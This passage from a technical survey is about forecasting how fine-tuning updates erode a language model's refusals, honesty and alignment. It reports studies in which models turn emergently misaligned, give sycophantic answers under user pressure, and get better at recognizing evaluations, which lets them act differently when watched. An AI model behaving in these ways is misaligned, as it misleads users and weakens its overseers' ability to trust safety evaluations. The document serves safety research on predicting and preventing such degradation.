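Even if the logits changed exactly linearly with the weights, the probabilities would not. Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, calculates how far a Taylor series for the loss can reach under this assumption. Suppose an update moves the weights a distance τ in a fixed direction, and logit k changes at the rate aₖ. The loss then contains the term

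log Σ wₖ exp(aₖτ)

where wₖ is the exponential of the starting logit. The sum is positive for every real τ, so the loss looks smooth. But a Taylor series converges only as far as the nearest point where the function breaks down, and that point can be a complex number. Here the function breaks down wherever the sum is zero.

With two tokens, the sum is zero when the two terms have equal size and opposite sign, which is possible because exp(iπ) = −1. If the starting logits differ by δ and their rates of change differ by Δ, the nearest such point lies at a distance of

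ρ = √(δ² + π²)/Δ

With more than two tokens, the series converges out to a distance of at least π/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest rates at which the logits change. It is therefore certain to converge if no difference between two logits changes by more than π. Beyond the exact limit of convergence, adding more terms can make the forecast worse.

Curvature alone can make a very large step look safe to extrapolate. When a model is confident, the curvature of its loss shrinks exponentially as the logit gap grows, but the radius of convergence, which limits how far the Taylor series can be extrapolated, grows only roughly in proportion to the gap.

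Sao trained six small networks to convergence and then took one gradient step of varying length from each. None lost its accuracy when the step was shorter than π/Δ, computed for the most sensitive training example. Most collapsed between one and ten times that length. Steps in 20 random directions gave a similar boundary. In another test, dividing the logits by a constant shifted the point of collapse roughly as the formula predicts.

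The experiments measured collapse in accuracy, not forecast error, and the largest networks used to test the single-step bound were far smaller than a chat model. The general bound may also be too strict for language models, because with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, the largest and smallest rates may belong to tokens the model would almost never choose.

### A refusal that looks secure

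The first few tokens often decide whether a model refuses, which is why Guo and colleagues could restore most refusals by starting each answer with a refusal phrase. A forecast of refusal therefore depends heavily on how softmax converts the first token's logits into probabilities.

Suppose again that "I" and "Sure" are the only plausible first tokens, and let z be the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". The probability of refusal is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 4, the probability is 98.2%, and its slope with respect to z is only 0.018. The table compares forecasts made from this point with the actual probability after z falls.

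| Fall in z | First-order forecast | Quadratic forecast | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 94.7% | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 85.2% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 89.4% | 68.1% | 26.9% |

If the refusal logit falls by 5, the linear forecast gives a refusal probability of about 0.89, but the true value is 0.27. The model has gone from almost always refusing to usually complying, while the forecast shows only a slight drop in refusals.

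Checking the convergence limit would not reveal this failure. With a starting gap of 4, the series converges for changes up to √(4² + π²), or about 5.09, so a fall of 5 is just within the limit. But the series converges so slowly that a few more terms don't help. A fourth-order forecast puts the probability near zero, and a fifth-order forecast puts it at −23%.

The log-probability of refusal has the same problem as a proxy. Its first-order forecast is a fall of 0.09, but it actually falls by 1.30, about 14 times as much. The refusal margin works better. With two possible tokens, the margin equals z, so its fall from 4 to −1 matches the linear forecast exactly. A forecaster can predict the margin first and then convert it to a probability. This removes the error from softmax but not any error in the predicted logits.

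Averaging over prompts can hide the approximation's error. Suppose 90 prompts start at z = 4 and 10 start at z = 0, and an update lowers z by 5 on all of them. The expected number of refusals starts at 93. The first-order forecast is that 73 will remain. Most of the predicted loss comes from the 10 borderline prompts, because the slope there is 14 times as steep. The actual expected number remaining is 24, and nearly all the loss comes from the 90 prompts that looked secure.

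These are calculations, not measurements of a single update. A whole fine-tuning run can produce shifts of this size. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, the drop in refusal openings after harmful fine-tuning corresponds to a fall of 2.7 to 5.9 in the log-odds. A single step at a typical fine-tuning learning rate probably moves most logits much less, which would help explain why one-step forecasts can work.

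### Noise in the measured change

A good forecast can look wrong because the measurement is noisy. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests, and a researcher samples one answer to each of n requests before an update and one after. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/n). With 100 requests, that is 4.2 percentage points. The researcher would need about 720,000 requests for a true change of 0.1 points to equal two standard errors. Always picking the most probable token removes the sampling noise, but then a small update may not change any answer.

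Random noise in the measured changes also limits the correlation that even a perfect forecast can reach. If this noise has the same standard deviation as the true changes, the expected correlation is about 0.71.

Judges also add errors that rating more answers doesn't remove. If a judge mislabels 5% of harmful answers and 5% of safe ones, the measured change is on average 90% of the true change. It is worse if the update changes the judge's error rate. For example, if an update makes the model's style slightly odd and the judge's false alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%, the measured attack success rate rises by about one percentage point with no change in safety. Some fine-tuned models do seem harder to judge, since the two judges in the study by Cao and colleagues agreed less often after full fine-tuning than after LoRA training.

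### Updates that rounding erases

Rounding weights to bfloat16 (BF16) can make the actual update differ from the one in the forecast. Near a weight w, neighboring BF16 numbers are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 apart. If the training software adds an update directly to a BF16 weight and rounds to the nearest number, any update smaller than |w|/512 leaves the weight unchanged. Mixed-precision training avoids this by adding updates to a master copy of the weights kept in 32-bit precision (FP32).

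In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) measured how many weight updates rounding erases in two models that control robots from images and instructions. In SmolVLA (450 million parameters), rounding erased 79% to 99% of updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and at least 96% at 10⁻⁵. In π0.5 (4.1 billion parameters), it erased more than 96% of updates to the BF16 weights at 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. With an FP32 copy, at most 0.2% of SmolVLA's weights stayed unchanged in a step.

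The problem was hard to see in the training loss. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a version of SmolVLA with most of its trainable weights in BF16 reached a loss of 0.45 but succeeded on only 4.3% of simulated tasks. With the FP32 master copy, the loss was 0.32 and the success rate was 49.3%. Singh also found that 9 of 12 open codebases for such models had a default or documented recipe that stored trainable weights in BF16 without a master copy. Five of those recipes used LoRA with learning rates high enough that updates of about that size would not be rounded away.

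Chen and colleagues measured how much of the first-order effect BF16 rounding removes in Llama 3.2 1B. They found the same pattern with FP16, a 16-bit format with three more significant binary digits, except that most of the effect survived at learning rates about eight times lower than with BF16. Stochastic rounding removes the rounding bias by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average update correct.

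A master copy preserves small updates, but the model may not use them right away because training software usually rounds the master copy to BF16 before each forward pass. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports this effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. About 99% of the rounded weights did not change in a step, although about 99% of the gradient's entries were nonzero.

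This delay can spoil a test of a one-step forecast. Near 0.02, BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. Suppose each step adds 0.00001 to a weight of that size. If training starts from a BF16 checkpoint, the master copy begins exactly on a BF16 number, so the rounded weight doesn't change until the seventh step, when it jumps by 12 times the size of one update. A researcher who ran the rounded model after the first step would see no effect from this weight, even though the master copy contains the full update. Later in the run, the master weights are scattered between BF16 numbers, so about one such weight in 12 jumps at each step. The average change is then roughly right, but it comes only from the weights that jumped.

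Over a longer run, many of the delayed changes appear in the model's weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6% to 18.8% of BF16 weights unchanged by the end, compared with 36% to 92% for reinforcement learning.

Merging a LoRA adapter into BF16 weights can also erase a small step. In the ASCENT experiments, the first LoRA step would change a typical entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is too small to alter a BF16 weight larger than about 0.00012. Keeping the adapter separate or merging it in FP32 avoids the problem. The rounding experiments showed that rounding alters updates in large models, but they did not measure refusals, so they don't show how much rounding distorts a safety forecast.

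### Checks before trusting a forecast

A forecaster can test the approximation on a copy of the model before applying an update. The copy should use FP32, because at low learning rates the effect of direct BF16 updates shrinks roughly with the square of the step size, which looks like curvature.

Applying half the update tests whether the full step is in the linear regime. D(1) is the measured change in the proxy after the full update, and D(½) is the change after half of it. In the linear regime, D(1) is twice D(½). If the change consists of a linear part and a quadratic part, the linear part equals 4D(½) − D(1) and should match the first-order forecast. A mismatch points to an error in the safety gradient or the update. In the refusal example, D(1) is −71.3 percentage points and D(½) is −16.4, a ratio of 4.3. The formula gives a linear part of +5.5 points, but the actual linear part is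 −8.8. A ratio far from 2 is therefore a reason to reject the forecast rather than correct it with this formula. The check requires measuring D(1), the change being forecast, so it saves work only if the forecaster runs it on a sample of updates and relies on forecasts for the rest.

To check the approximation, the forecaster moves a copy of the model halfway along the update, recomputes the safety gradient and takes its inner product with the full update. If the result differs greatly from the original forecast, the gradient has changed too much for a linear approximation. In the refusal example, the slope rises from 0.018 at the start to 0.149 at the midpoint, so this check reveals the problem.

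Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) show in *LCA* how much the extra gradients can help. They trained small image-recognition networks from scratch and added up the first-order forecasts of the change in training loss over each run. These sums overstated the fall in loss by between 75% and more than 4,000%. They then averaged the gradients at the start, midpoint and end of each step, giving the midpoint four times the weight of each of the others, and divided the step again if its error was still too large. This reduced the total error to less than 0.3%. Fine-tuning usually takes gentler steps, so the uncorrected errors should be smaller. For the refusal example, the same weighted average predicts a fall of 67.6 points, compared with the original forecast of 8.8 and the true fall of 71.3.

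A forecaster can compare two proxies with different weaknesses, such as the refusal margin for a phrase the model often uses and the score of a differentiable judge. If their forecasts have opposite signs, the forecaster can't say whether the update makes the model safer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both proxies may miss the same kind of harmful answer. The forecasts may also differ in size. In the refusal example, the log-probability forecast gives a 90% chance of refusal, while the margin forecast gives 27%. When forecasts differ this much, the forecaster should generate and judge real answers before accepting the update.

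## How a forecast goes stale over many steps

A one-step forecast can pass every check and still predict the rest of the run poorly. Fine-tuning takes anywhere from 25 steps to several thousand, and a company deciding whether to train a model needs to know about all of them. Simply multiplying the first step's forecast by the number of steps fails because the safety gradient, the task gradient and the curvature all change as the weights move. A forecaster therefore has to keep computing new forecasts, and more often if the old ones quickly become inaccurate.

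### Why the starting forecast does not add up

The safety change over T steps is the sum of the changes at each step. To first order, this is

S(θ_T) − S(θ_0) ≈ ∇S(θ_0)·Δθ_0 + ∇S(θ_1)·Δθ_1 + … + ∇S(θ_{T−1})·Δθ_{T−1}

Before training, the forecaster knows only the first term. Every later term depends on weights that do not exist yet.

A change in the task gradient alone can make the sum of one-step forecasts wrong. Suppose a model has one weight w, which starts at 0, and a task loss of ½(w − 1)². With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves w by 0.1 on the first step. Multiplying by 25 gives a forecast of 2.5, but the steps shrink as the loss falls, so w is only 0.93 after 25 steps. If safety falls by 1 per unit of w, the starting forecast overstates the damage by a factor of 2.7.

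Suppose the forecaster knows all T updates in advance, and each has length s and points the same way. If the forecaster recomputes the safety gradient at every step, the curvature error is at most T(L/2)s², where L limits how fast that gradient can change. Using the starting gradient throughout raises the limit to T²(L/2)s², and recomputing it every K steps gives a limit of TK(L/2)s². In an 80-step run, the limit is therefore 80 times as high with the starting gradient as with a gradient recomputed at every step, and 16 times as high with one recomputed every 16 steps. The error limit grows more slowly if the updates partly cancel.

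A quadratic forecast corrects for a changing gradient, but only while the curvature stays roughly constant. In Guo and colleagues' 25-step Alpaca run, the largest safety eigenvalue of one late matrix rose 11.2-fold.

### How long a safety gradient lasts in ASCENT

ASCENT recomputes the safety gradient during training, and Qi and colleagues measured how long each estimate stays usable. They took the 32 strongest components of a matrix's safety gradient, trained for k more steps, estimated the components again and calculated the cosine similarity between the two estimates. They call this similarity retention and average it over the matrices. A value of 1 means the direction is unchanged, and a negative value means it has reversed.

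Retention stayed high over many steps and declined gradually. The researchers set a threshold of 0.8 and found that 16 steps was the longest interval at which all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks remained above it. This interval divides their 80-step runs into five stages.

A retention of 0.8 means the safety gradient has rotated by about 37 degrees. For an update along the old gradient, this is a modest error, because the true first-order effect is 80% of the forecast if the gradient's length hasn't changed. The same rotation matters more for an ordinary task update, which may be nearly perpendicular to the safety gradient. If the update's cosine similarity with the old gradient is 0.1, its similarity with the new one could be as low as −0.52 or as high as 0.68 at the extremes, so the forecast can have the wrong sign even when retention is high.

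Retention also does not measure changes in the gradient's length, so a forecaster should track length as well. When the logit gap between refusing and complying shrinks from 4 to 0, the refusal probability becomes 14 times as sensitive to further changes in the gap. If the gradient of the gap stays the same, retention is 1, but a forecast based on the old safety gradient is too small by a factor of 14.

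The 16-step interval is also specific to one learning rate. With LoRA steps of roughly 0.001 per matrix, 16 steps in a straight line cover about 0.016, less than half the distance of a single AdamW step in full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Distance moved is probably a better guide to when a forecast goes stale than the number of steps, although direction matters too.

Qi and colleagues also varied the interval and measured the attack success rate at the end of training, averaged over the four models.

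| Steps between recalibrations | SAMSum summaries | AG News classification | GSM8K mathematics | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.3% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| 12 | 9.8% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| 16 | 11.1% | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 7.2% | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| 24 | 15.8% | 9.0% | 11.7% | 10.4% |

The rate rises over the whole range, and faster beyond 16 steps, so 16 is a compromise rather than a point where forecasts suddenly fail. Lengthening the interval from 4 to 16 steps improved task scores by about two points, and going beyond 16 added only 0.1.

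### Fixed directions against refreshed ones

An extension of the earlier dampening experiment, which covered two models and four tasks, gives a more direct comparison. The original version used the same safety directions for the whole run and lowered the attack success rate by 20.2 points, to an average of about 12%. Recomputing the directions every 16 steps lowered it by 24.4 points, to about 8%. Recomputing did better in all eight cases, by 3.5 to 5.5 points.

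Part of that gain could come from additional safety updates. At each recalibration, ASCENT also changes the weights in the direction that should raise safety most, so the refreshed version received several of these updates and the fixed version only one.

A control experiment suggests that the extra safety updates contribute little by themselves. When the researchers kept the periodic updates but removed the dampening, the attack success rate fell by 13.6 points on average, barely more than the 13.4 points from a single update at the start. Most of the 4.2-point gain therefore probably comes from dampening along current directions. However, the later updates may help only when dampening protects their effect. Testing a version that refreshed the directions without further safety updates would settle this.

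The fixed directions still produced most of the benefit over 80 small steps. For a run like this one, a forecaster who can compute only one safety gradient can expect it to still be of some use by the end, but refreshing it a few times is clearly worthwhile.

### How curvature can bend a harmless path

Updating the forecast matters most when the first one predicts no damage. Springer and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning often starts with such a forecast, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then turns the weights toward directions in which safety behavior is sensitive to change.

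After a short training time t, the weights have moved by −tg + ½t²H_ft g, where g and H_ft are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned model's weights θ*. The second term appears because the velocity −g(θ) changes as the weights move, giving an acceleration of H_ft g. For plain gradient descent, t is the learning rate times the number of steps.

Let P be the projection onto the sensitive directions. If Pg is zero, the first term vanishes in those directions, and the displacement there is ½t²PH_ft g. Safety damage, measured by the KL divergence from the aligned model, is approximately half the curvature times the squared displacement. The damage therefore grows with t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply it by 16. If g did overlap with the sensitive directions, the displacement would grow with t and the damage with t².

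Springer and colleagues call the circumstances in which this happens the Alignment Instability Condition. It has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity. The Fisher matrix F has d eigenvalues of at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality. The fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those d directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling. The acceleration does have such a component, so ‖F^½PH_ft g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

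A model with two weights, u and v, shows the mechanism. Both start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is −u + uv, and the damage is 500v² nats. The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only u and causes no damage. Once u is positive, making v negative lowers the loss, so later steps change v too. After training time t, u is t and v is −½t² to leading order, so the damage is 125t⁴, which is 0.0125 nats at t = 0.1 and 0.2 nats at t = 0.2.

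The first forecast is zero, so multiplying it by any number of steps still gives zero. But a new first-order forecast at t = 0.1 gives a damage rate of 0.5 nats per unit of training time. This is a strong reason to forecast again early in the run, even when the first forecast is reassuring.

Springer and colleagues derive their law for plain gradient descent in the limit of small steps. Adam would change the timing because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. It would move v at almost full speed from the second step, even though the gradient is tiny, so the displacement would grow roughly with t and the damage with t².

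### A gap in the fourth-power proof

The proof combines two results. One is a lower bound on damage, which is half the squared displacement in the sensitive directions, weighted by the Fisher matrix, minus an error of order ‖θ − θ*‖³. The other is the t² growth of that displacement. Together they give

damage ≥ γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³

for some constant C, even if the initial overlap is exactly zero. The error is cubic in the total distance moved, and most of that distance is along the harmless direction −g, so it grows as t³. Early in training, t³ is much larger than t⁴. At t = 0.01, t³ is a millionth and t⁴ a hundred-millionth. The right-hand side is then negative unless C is tiny, and a negative lower bound on a quantity that can't be negative is no information. Springer and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their appendix that the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴. A second appendix lets the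 sensitive directions rotate during training but carries over the same cubic error.

More careful algebra can't prove the statement in general, because it has counterexamples. One comes from changing the damage in the two-weight model from 500v² to 500(v + ½u²)². The new damage is a valid KL divergence, for example between bell curves of fixed width whose center depends on v + ½u². It has the same curvature at the start, and all three conditions still hold. But along the training path, ½u² cancels v almost exactly, so the damage grows as t⁸ and is less than a ten-millionth of a nat at t = 0.1.

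The fourth power is still a reasonable expectation if the Fisher curvature along g is exactly zero. In that case the log-probability of every answer changes only at order t², and the KL divergence is about half the average of the squares of those changes. But the argument doesn't guarantee a minimum for the coefficient of t⁴, because the changes come partly from the bending of the path and partly from the curvature of the model's outputs along g, and the two can reinforce or cancel.

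Springer and colleagues also did not measure the exponent. Their experiments show that the Fisher eigenvalues fall off steeply and compare the Overlap Score with the harmfulness of finished models, but they do not track damage over training time or estimate γ, which sets the strength of the bending. Their description of the damage as "structurally inevitable" therefore applies at most to runs that meet the third condition, and nobody has shown how common those runs are. A direct test would record the KL divergence on harmful prompts at many early steps and check whether it rises 16-fold each time the training time doubles.

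The theory's finding that the path bends is useful for forecasting, but its exponent is not. The true growth could follow t², t⁴ or t⁸, so extrapolating a t⁴ curve from two early measurements would be unsafe.

### Fast early drift and late damage

Wang and colleagues tracked a full fine-tuning run while developing SQSD. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 Dolly examples for 6,250 steps. At each checkpoint, they projected the total weight change onto the danger direction. They used a reward model to rate the safety of Qwen3-8B's answers, with higher scores for safer ones.

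The weights moved quickly at first, with the projection rising from 0 to 6 while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped from 4 to below 1. At the early rate of one point for every six units of drift, losing those last three points would have taken 18 more units. Even a run on 50,000 Alpaca examples drifted only about 12 units in total, and it ended with a safety score of −0.3.

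A forecast fitted to the first phase would have badly understated the damage in the second. The softmax function may explain this, because it makes a refusal probability near 1 fall slowly at first and much faster as the logit gap closes. This could happen without the path bending, so the two-phase pattern doesn't confirm the theory of Springer and colleagues.

The two phases also appeared in Qwen3-8B on Alpaca and in Llama-2-7B-Chat on both datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed them on Dolly, but its safety declined more evenly on Alpaca. The link between drift and damage is a correlation, and part of the drift may have little to do with danger. Wang and colleagues made the danger direction with supervised fine-tuning and the safety direction with DPO, so a benign supervised run could move toward the danger direction simply because both come from supervised fine-tuning.

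They also calculated sensitivity, the safety lost per unit of drift, between checkpoints 150 steps apart. In all eight combinations of model, dataset and danger direction that they list, the five most sensitive checkpoints came from the second half of the run. Sensitivity also affected the risk scores. When they computed SQSD for Qwen3-8B on Dolly at an insensitive point, the gap in attack success rate between the riskiest and safest groups shrank from 68.7 to 37.3 points.

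A schedule spaced evenly by weight movement would suit such a run poorly, because most of the effort would go into the early phase. The forecaster needs to recompute the safety gradient more often once the gradient's length starts to grow, even if the weights have slowed down. Forecasting the refusal margin instead of the judged score could also help, because the margin may keep falling steadily while the score still looks stable.

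### Sudden changes in emergent misalignment

Some studies of emergent misalignment describe an even more abrupt change. In 2025, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can change a weight matrix in only one pattern at a time, and reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behavior. If a reliable warning of such transitions appeared in the weights or gradients, a forecaster could wait for it before computing a new forecast.

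Two candidates are a peak in the length of the training gradient and a sudden turn in the adapter's direction. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for both in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, with a rank-1 adapter in one setting and rank-32 adapters in another. At regular checkpoints, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had a judge count the misaligned ones.

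The misaligned share rose sharply soon after training on risky advice began, but the gradient's only clear peak was near step 200, and the researchers consider it spurious. To detect turns, they compared the adapter's movement over the five steps before each point with its movement over the five steps after. This measure also jumped near step 200 in the first phase, but not in the two later ones. They conclude that the signal does not consistently track misbehavior.

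The researchers had a similar problem with recovery. At first, just five steps on 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when they matched the lengths. A batch that differs only in style can move the measured behavior within a few steps, so a switch to a new dataset calls for a new forecast straight away.

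Even a real peak in the gradient may come before the damage. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) reports that the main behavioral change comes later in training than the gradient peak. It attributes only about 3% of the total shift in behavior to alignment, which deteriorates last, after style and persona. A forecaster who checks the model at the peak, finds it still aligned and stops checking would miss the change. A peak is a good reason to forecast more often over the next steps, but forecasting should continue even without one.

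### When early stopping works

If the damage comes late, one response is to stop the run before then. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this on 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. About every five steps, each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

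A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one. Only 7 of 23 combinations of model and random seed met this criterion. The table shows the last checkpoint before the end of training at which the gap between the two versions was not significant.

| Last safe step, out of 40 | Model | Seed | Share of the coding task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
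| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 93.3% |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 100% |
| 12 | Qwen3-235B | 200 | 75.1% |
| 24 | Qwen3-235B | 100 | 96.6% |
| 28 | Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 87.2% |
| 32 | Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 100% |
| 36 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by then, and at least 90% in five of the seven cases. So most of the misalignment in these runs came from training that taught the models little more of the task.

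The safe step varied too much to serve as a rule. For Qwen3-235B, changing only the seed moved it from step 24 to step 12. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it was step 8, so a forecaster who used ASCENT's 16-step interval would have had only the starting forecast when the model became misaligned. In a 40-step run of this kind, making a new forecast every few steps would be safer.

The dates also lean somewhat late. Schreiber and Goldstein worked backward from the end of each finished run and took the latest checkpoint at which the difference had a p-value of 0.05 or more. A non-significant difference can still be real, and choosing the latest such checkpoint favors late dates. A developer watching a live run doesn't have the later checkpoints and would have to decide on noisier evidence.

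Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice left less room for early stopping. All 12 models became misaligned on the same benchmark, on average 38.6% of the way through training, and no run had a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of the task learned. The training data directly teach disregard for people's safety, which the benchmark also measures, so the models become misaligned as they learn the task. Refreshing the forecast can show this overlap early, but it can't make early stopping work when no checkpoint is both safe and good at the task.

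The researchers could not get intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The gap between the insecure and secure versions fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. A forecast should also stay valid for more steps when each step is smaller, although the study did not test forecasts.

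A model stopped at an apparently safe step may be less safe than it appears. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, whereas the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 deteriorated about as much as its secure-code control. The Qwen weights had evidently changed in ways that neutral sentence openings did not reveal. A forecaster who relies on neutral openings to decide when to forecast again could do so too late, so the safety measure should include adversarial prompts from the first step.

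## Forecasting honesty and other traits

Refusal is fairly well suited to gradient-based forecasting, because the gradient can be computed from a few stock phrases and a judge can usually recognize a refusal from the answer alone. Honesty is less suited, because the honest answer is different for every question and judging it requires knowing what the model believes. An update can also reduce truthfulness while barely changing refusals, as Schreiber and Goldstein found when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code.

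### Why honesty is a harder target

An honesty score from MASK depends on both the neutral answer and the pressured one, and an update can change both.

Suppose a model chooses between one true and one false answer and always gives the more probable one. Its margin, the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one, is 3 for the neutral question and 1 under pressure. An update that lowers both margins by 2 leaves the neutral answer true but makes the pressured answer false, so the model lies. An update twice as large makes both answers false. MASK would then count a mistaken belief instead of a lie, and the honesty score would recover. A forecast that grows in proportion to the update can't predict both results.

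Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, also includes more than one behavior. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every base model deferred to a claim placed in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every checkpoint with later training. A safety gradient computed from prompts that test deference to a claim could miss an update that affects only whether the model drops its answer after an objection.

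A model can be right to change its answer when a user offers good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates yielding to pressure from updating on evidence. A measure that penalized every changed answer would count growing stubbornness as progress, much as a refusal measure without harmless prompts rewards over-refusal.

### Choosing a proxy

The simplest proxy is the margin between a true and a false answer to a prompt x:

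h(θ) = log p(true answer | x; θ) − log p(false answer | x; θ)

Its first-order forecast works like the one for the refusal margin, with the true and false answers in place of the refusal and the helpful answer. The calculation takes little compute, but someone has to write both answers for every question. It measures accuracy rather than honesty. To measure honesty, the forecaster would have to replace the true answer with the model's own neutral answer and add pressure to the prompt.

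Sampling answers and having a judge score them removes the need for prewritten answers and captures evasion. However, the judge must be given the facts or the model's neutral answer, and judges disagree. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score 100 completions for general alignment, Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their main judge gave the same score in 94% of repeated ratings, so repeating its ratings did not reveal this disagreement.

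A third option is the measure from Concept Influence, the model's activation along a trait direction such as a persona vector. It is differentiable and doesn't depend on one written answer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), researchers extracted such a direction from pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses. They checked that steering models by adding or subtracting it made them more or less sycophantic, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. They call strong activation only "suggestive" evidence that a dataset contributes to sycophancy. Steering shows that the direction can affect behavior in the original model, but a fine-tuning update could change behavior through a different mechanism or weaken the direction's effect.

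If trainers add the direction to the activations during fine-tuning, the forecast has to include it. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) models the probability of a sycophantic answer as p = 1/(1 + e^−(z + κβ)), where z is the learned margin, β the strength of the added direction and κ its effect. The derivative of the training loss with respect to z is p − 1. At z = 0, this is −0.5 without the added direction and −0.12 if the direction raises the margin by 2, so a forecast that left the direction out would overestimate the push toward sycophancy by a factor of four. Training with the direction and then removing it can therefore leave the model less sycophantic than ordinary training on the same data.

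A change in one trait is also a poor predictor of changes in others. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on sycophantic data raised other measures of misalignment by less than 5 points. However, three of the four models became significantly better at recognizing evaluations, which could make a later honesty score less representative of ordinary use.

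### Facts and their negations

Chang and colleagues worked out what it would take for a step toward a true statement to also make its negation less likely. Let s(q) be the log-probability of the answer that completes statement q, and let φ_q be its gradient. An update Δθ changes s(q) by about φ_q·Δθ. For the negation's log-probability to change by the opposite amount under every possible update, its gradient must be −φ_q, so the two gradients must have a cosine similarity of −1.

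In three models, the average similarity between the gradients for a prompt and its negation was between 0.62 and 0.86. The gradients were computed on 410 pairs of prompts built from 41 templates, and only for the last transformer block and the output matrix. If the two gradients are equally long and have a similarity of 0.85, a step along the first that raises the log-probability of "Paris" by 1 after "The capital of France is" also raises it by 0.85 after "The capital of France is not". A truthfulness measure that subtracts the second log-probability from the first therefore gains only 0.15, whereas a forecaster who assumed that the second would fall by 1 would have predicted a gain of 2.

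Part of this overlap probably comes from the shared answer. The output matrix's gradient depends on the answer token and the final activations, and both prompts end in "Paris" after almost the same words. The high similarity still shows that a forecast for one wording can have the wrong sign for another, but it doesn't show that the model confuses a fact with its negation when someone asks a direct question.

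Including the negated prompts in the measure solves this problem, because the forecast for each prompt can still be accurate for small updates. If the gradients for a fact and its negation aren't parallel, there is also an update that raises the fact and lowers the negation. The cosines rule out only an automatic link that holds for every update.

Reversing a statement imposes another condition. "Tom is Ann's child" and "Ann is Tom's parent" are equivalent, so they need identical gradients. Chang and colleagues prove that a model could satisfy this condition and the one for negation together, if its gradients separate the pair of entities from the relation between them. But conclusions that combine two facts create a contradiction. Suppose a rule F computes the gradient of "p and q" from the gradients of p and q, and is linear in each of them. Then:

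1. "p and p" means the same as p, so F(φ_p, φ_p) = φ_p.
2. "Not p and not p" means the same as "not p", so F(−φ_p, −φ_p) = −φ_p.
3. F is linear in each gradient, so the two minus signs cancel and F(−φ_p, −φ_p) = F(φ_p, φ_p) = φ_p.

Steps 2 and 3 agree only if φ_p is zero, in which case no update could change p to first order. The linearity of F follows from the strong assumption that if a weighted sum of gradients is zero, it stays zero after "and q" is added to each statement. Real models also fail the negation condition. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every update, but a particular update may still carry over to the right conclusions. A forecaster has to compute a gradient for each conclusion that matters, and no test set can contain all of those conclusions.

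### The subliminal-learning theorem

First-order analysis can also reveal a change in a trait that can't be seen in the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model, on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and proved a theorem that explains it for a single small step.

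The theorem requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher has moved a small distance Δθ_T, and the student takes one small enough step of gradient descent toward the teacher's outputs. The inputs can be about anything. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the proof. With squared error as the student's loss, it runs as follows:

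1. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔθ_T.
2. A gradient step on the student's loss is therefore Δθ_S = ηJᵀJΔθ_T.
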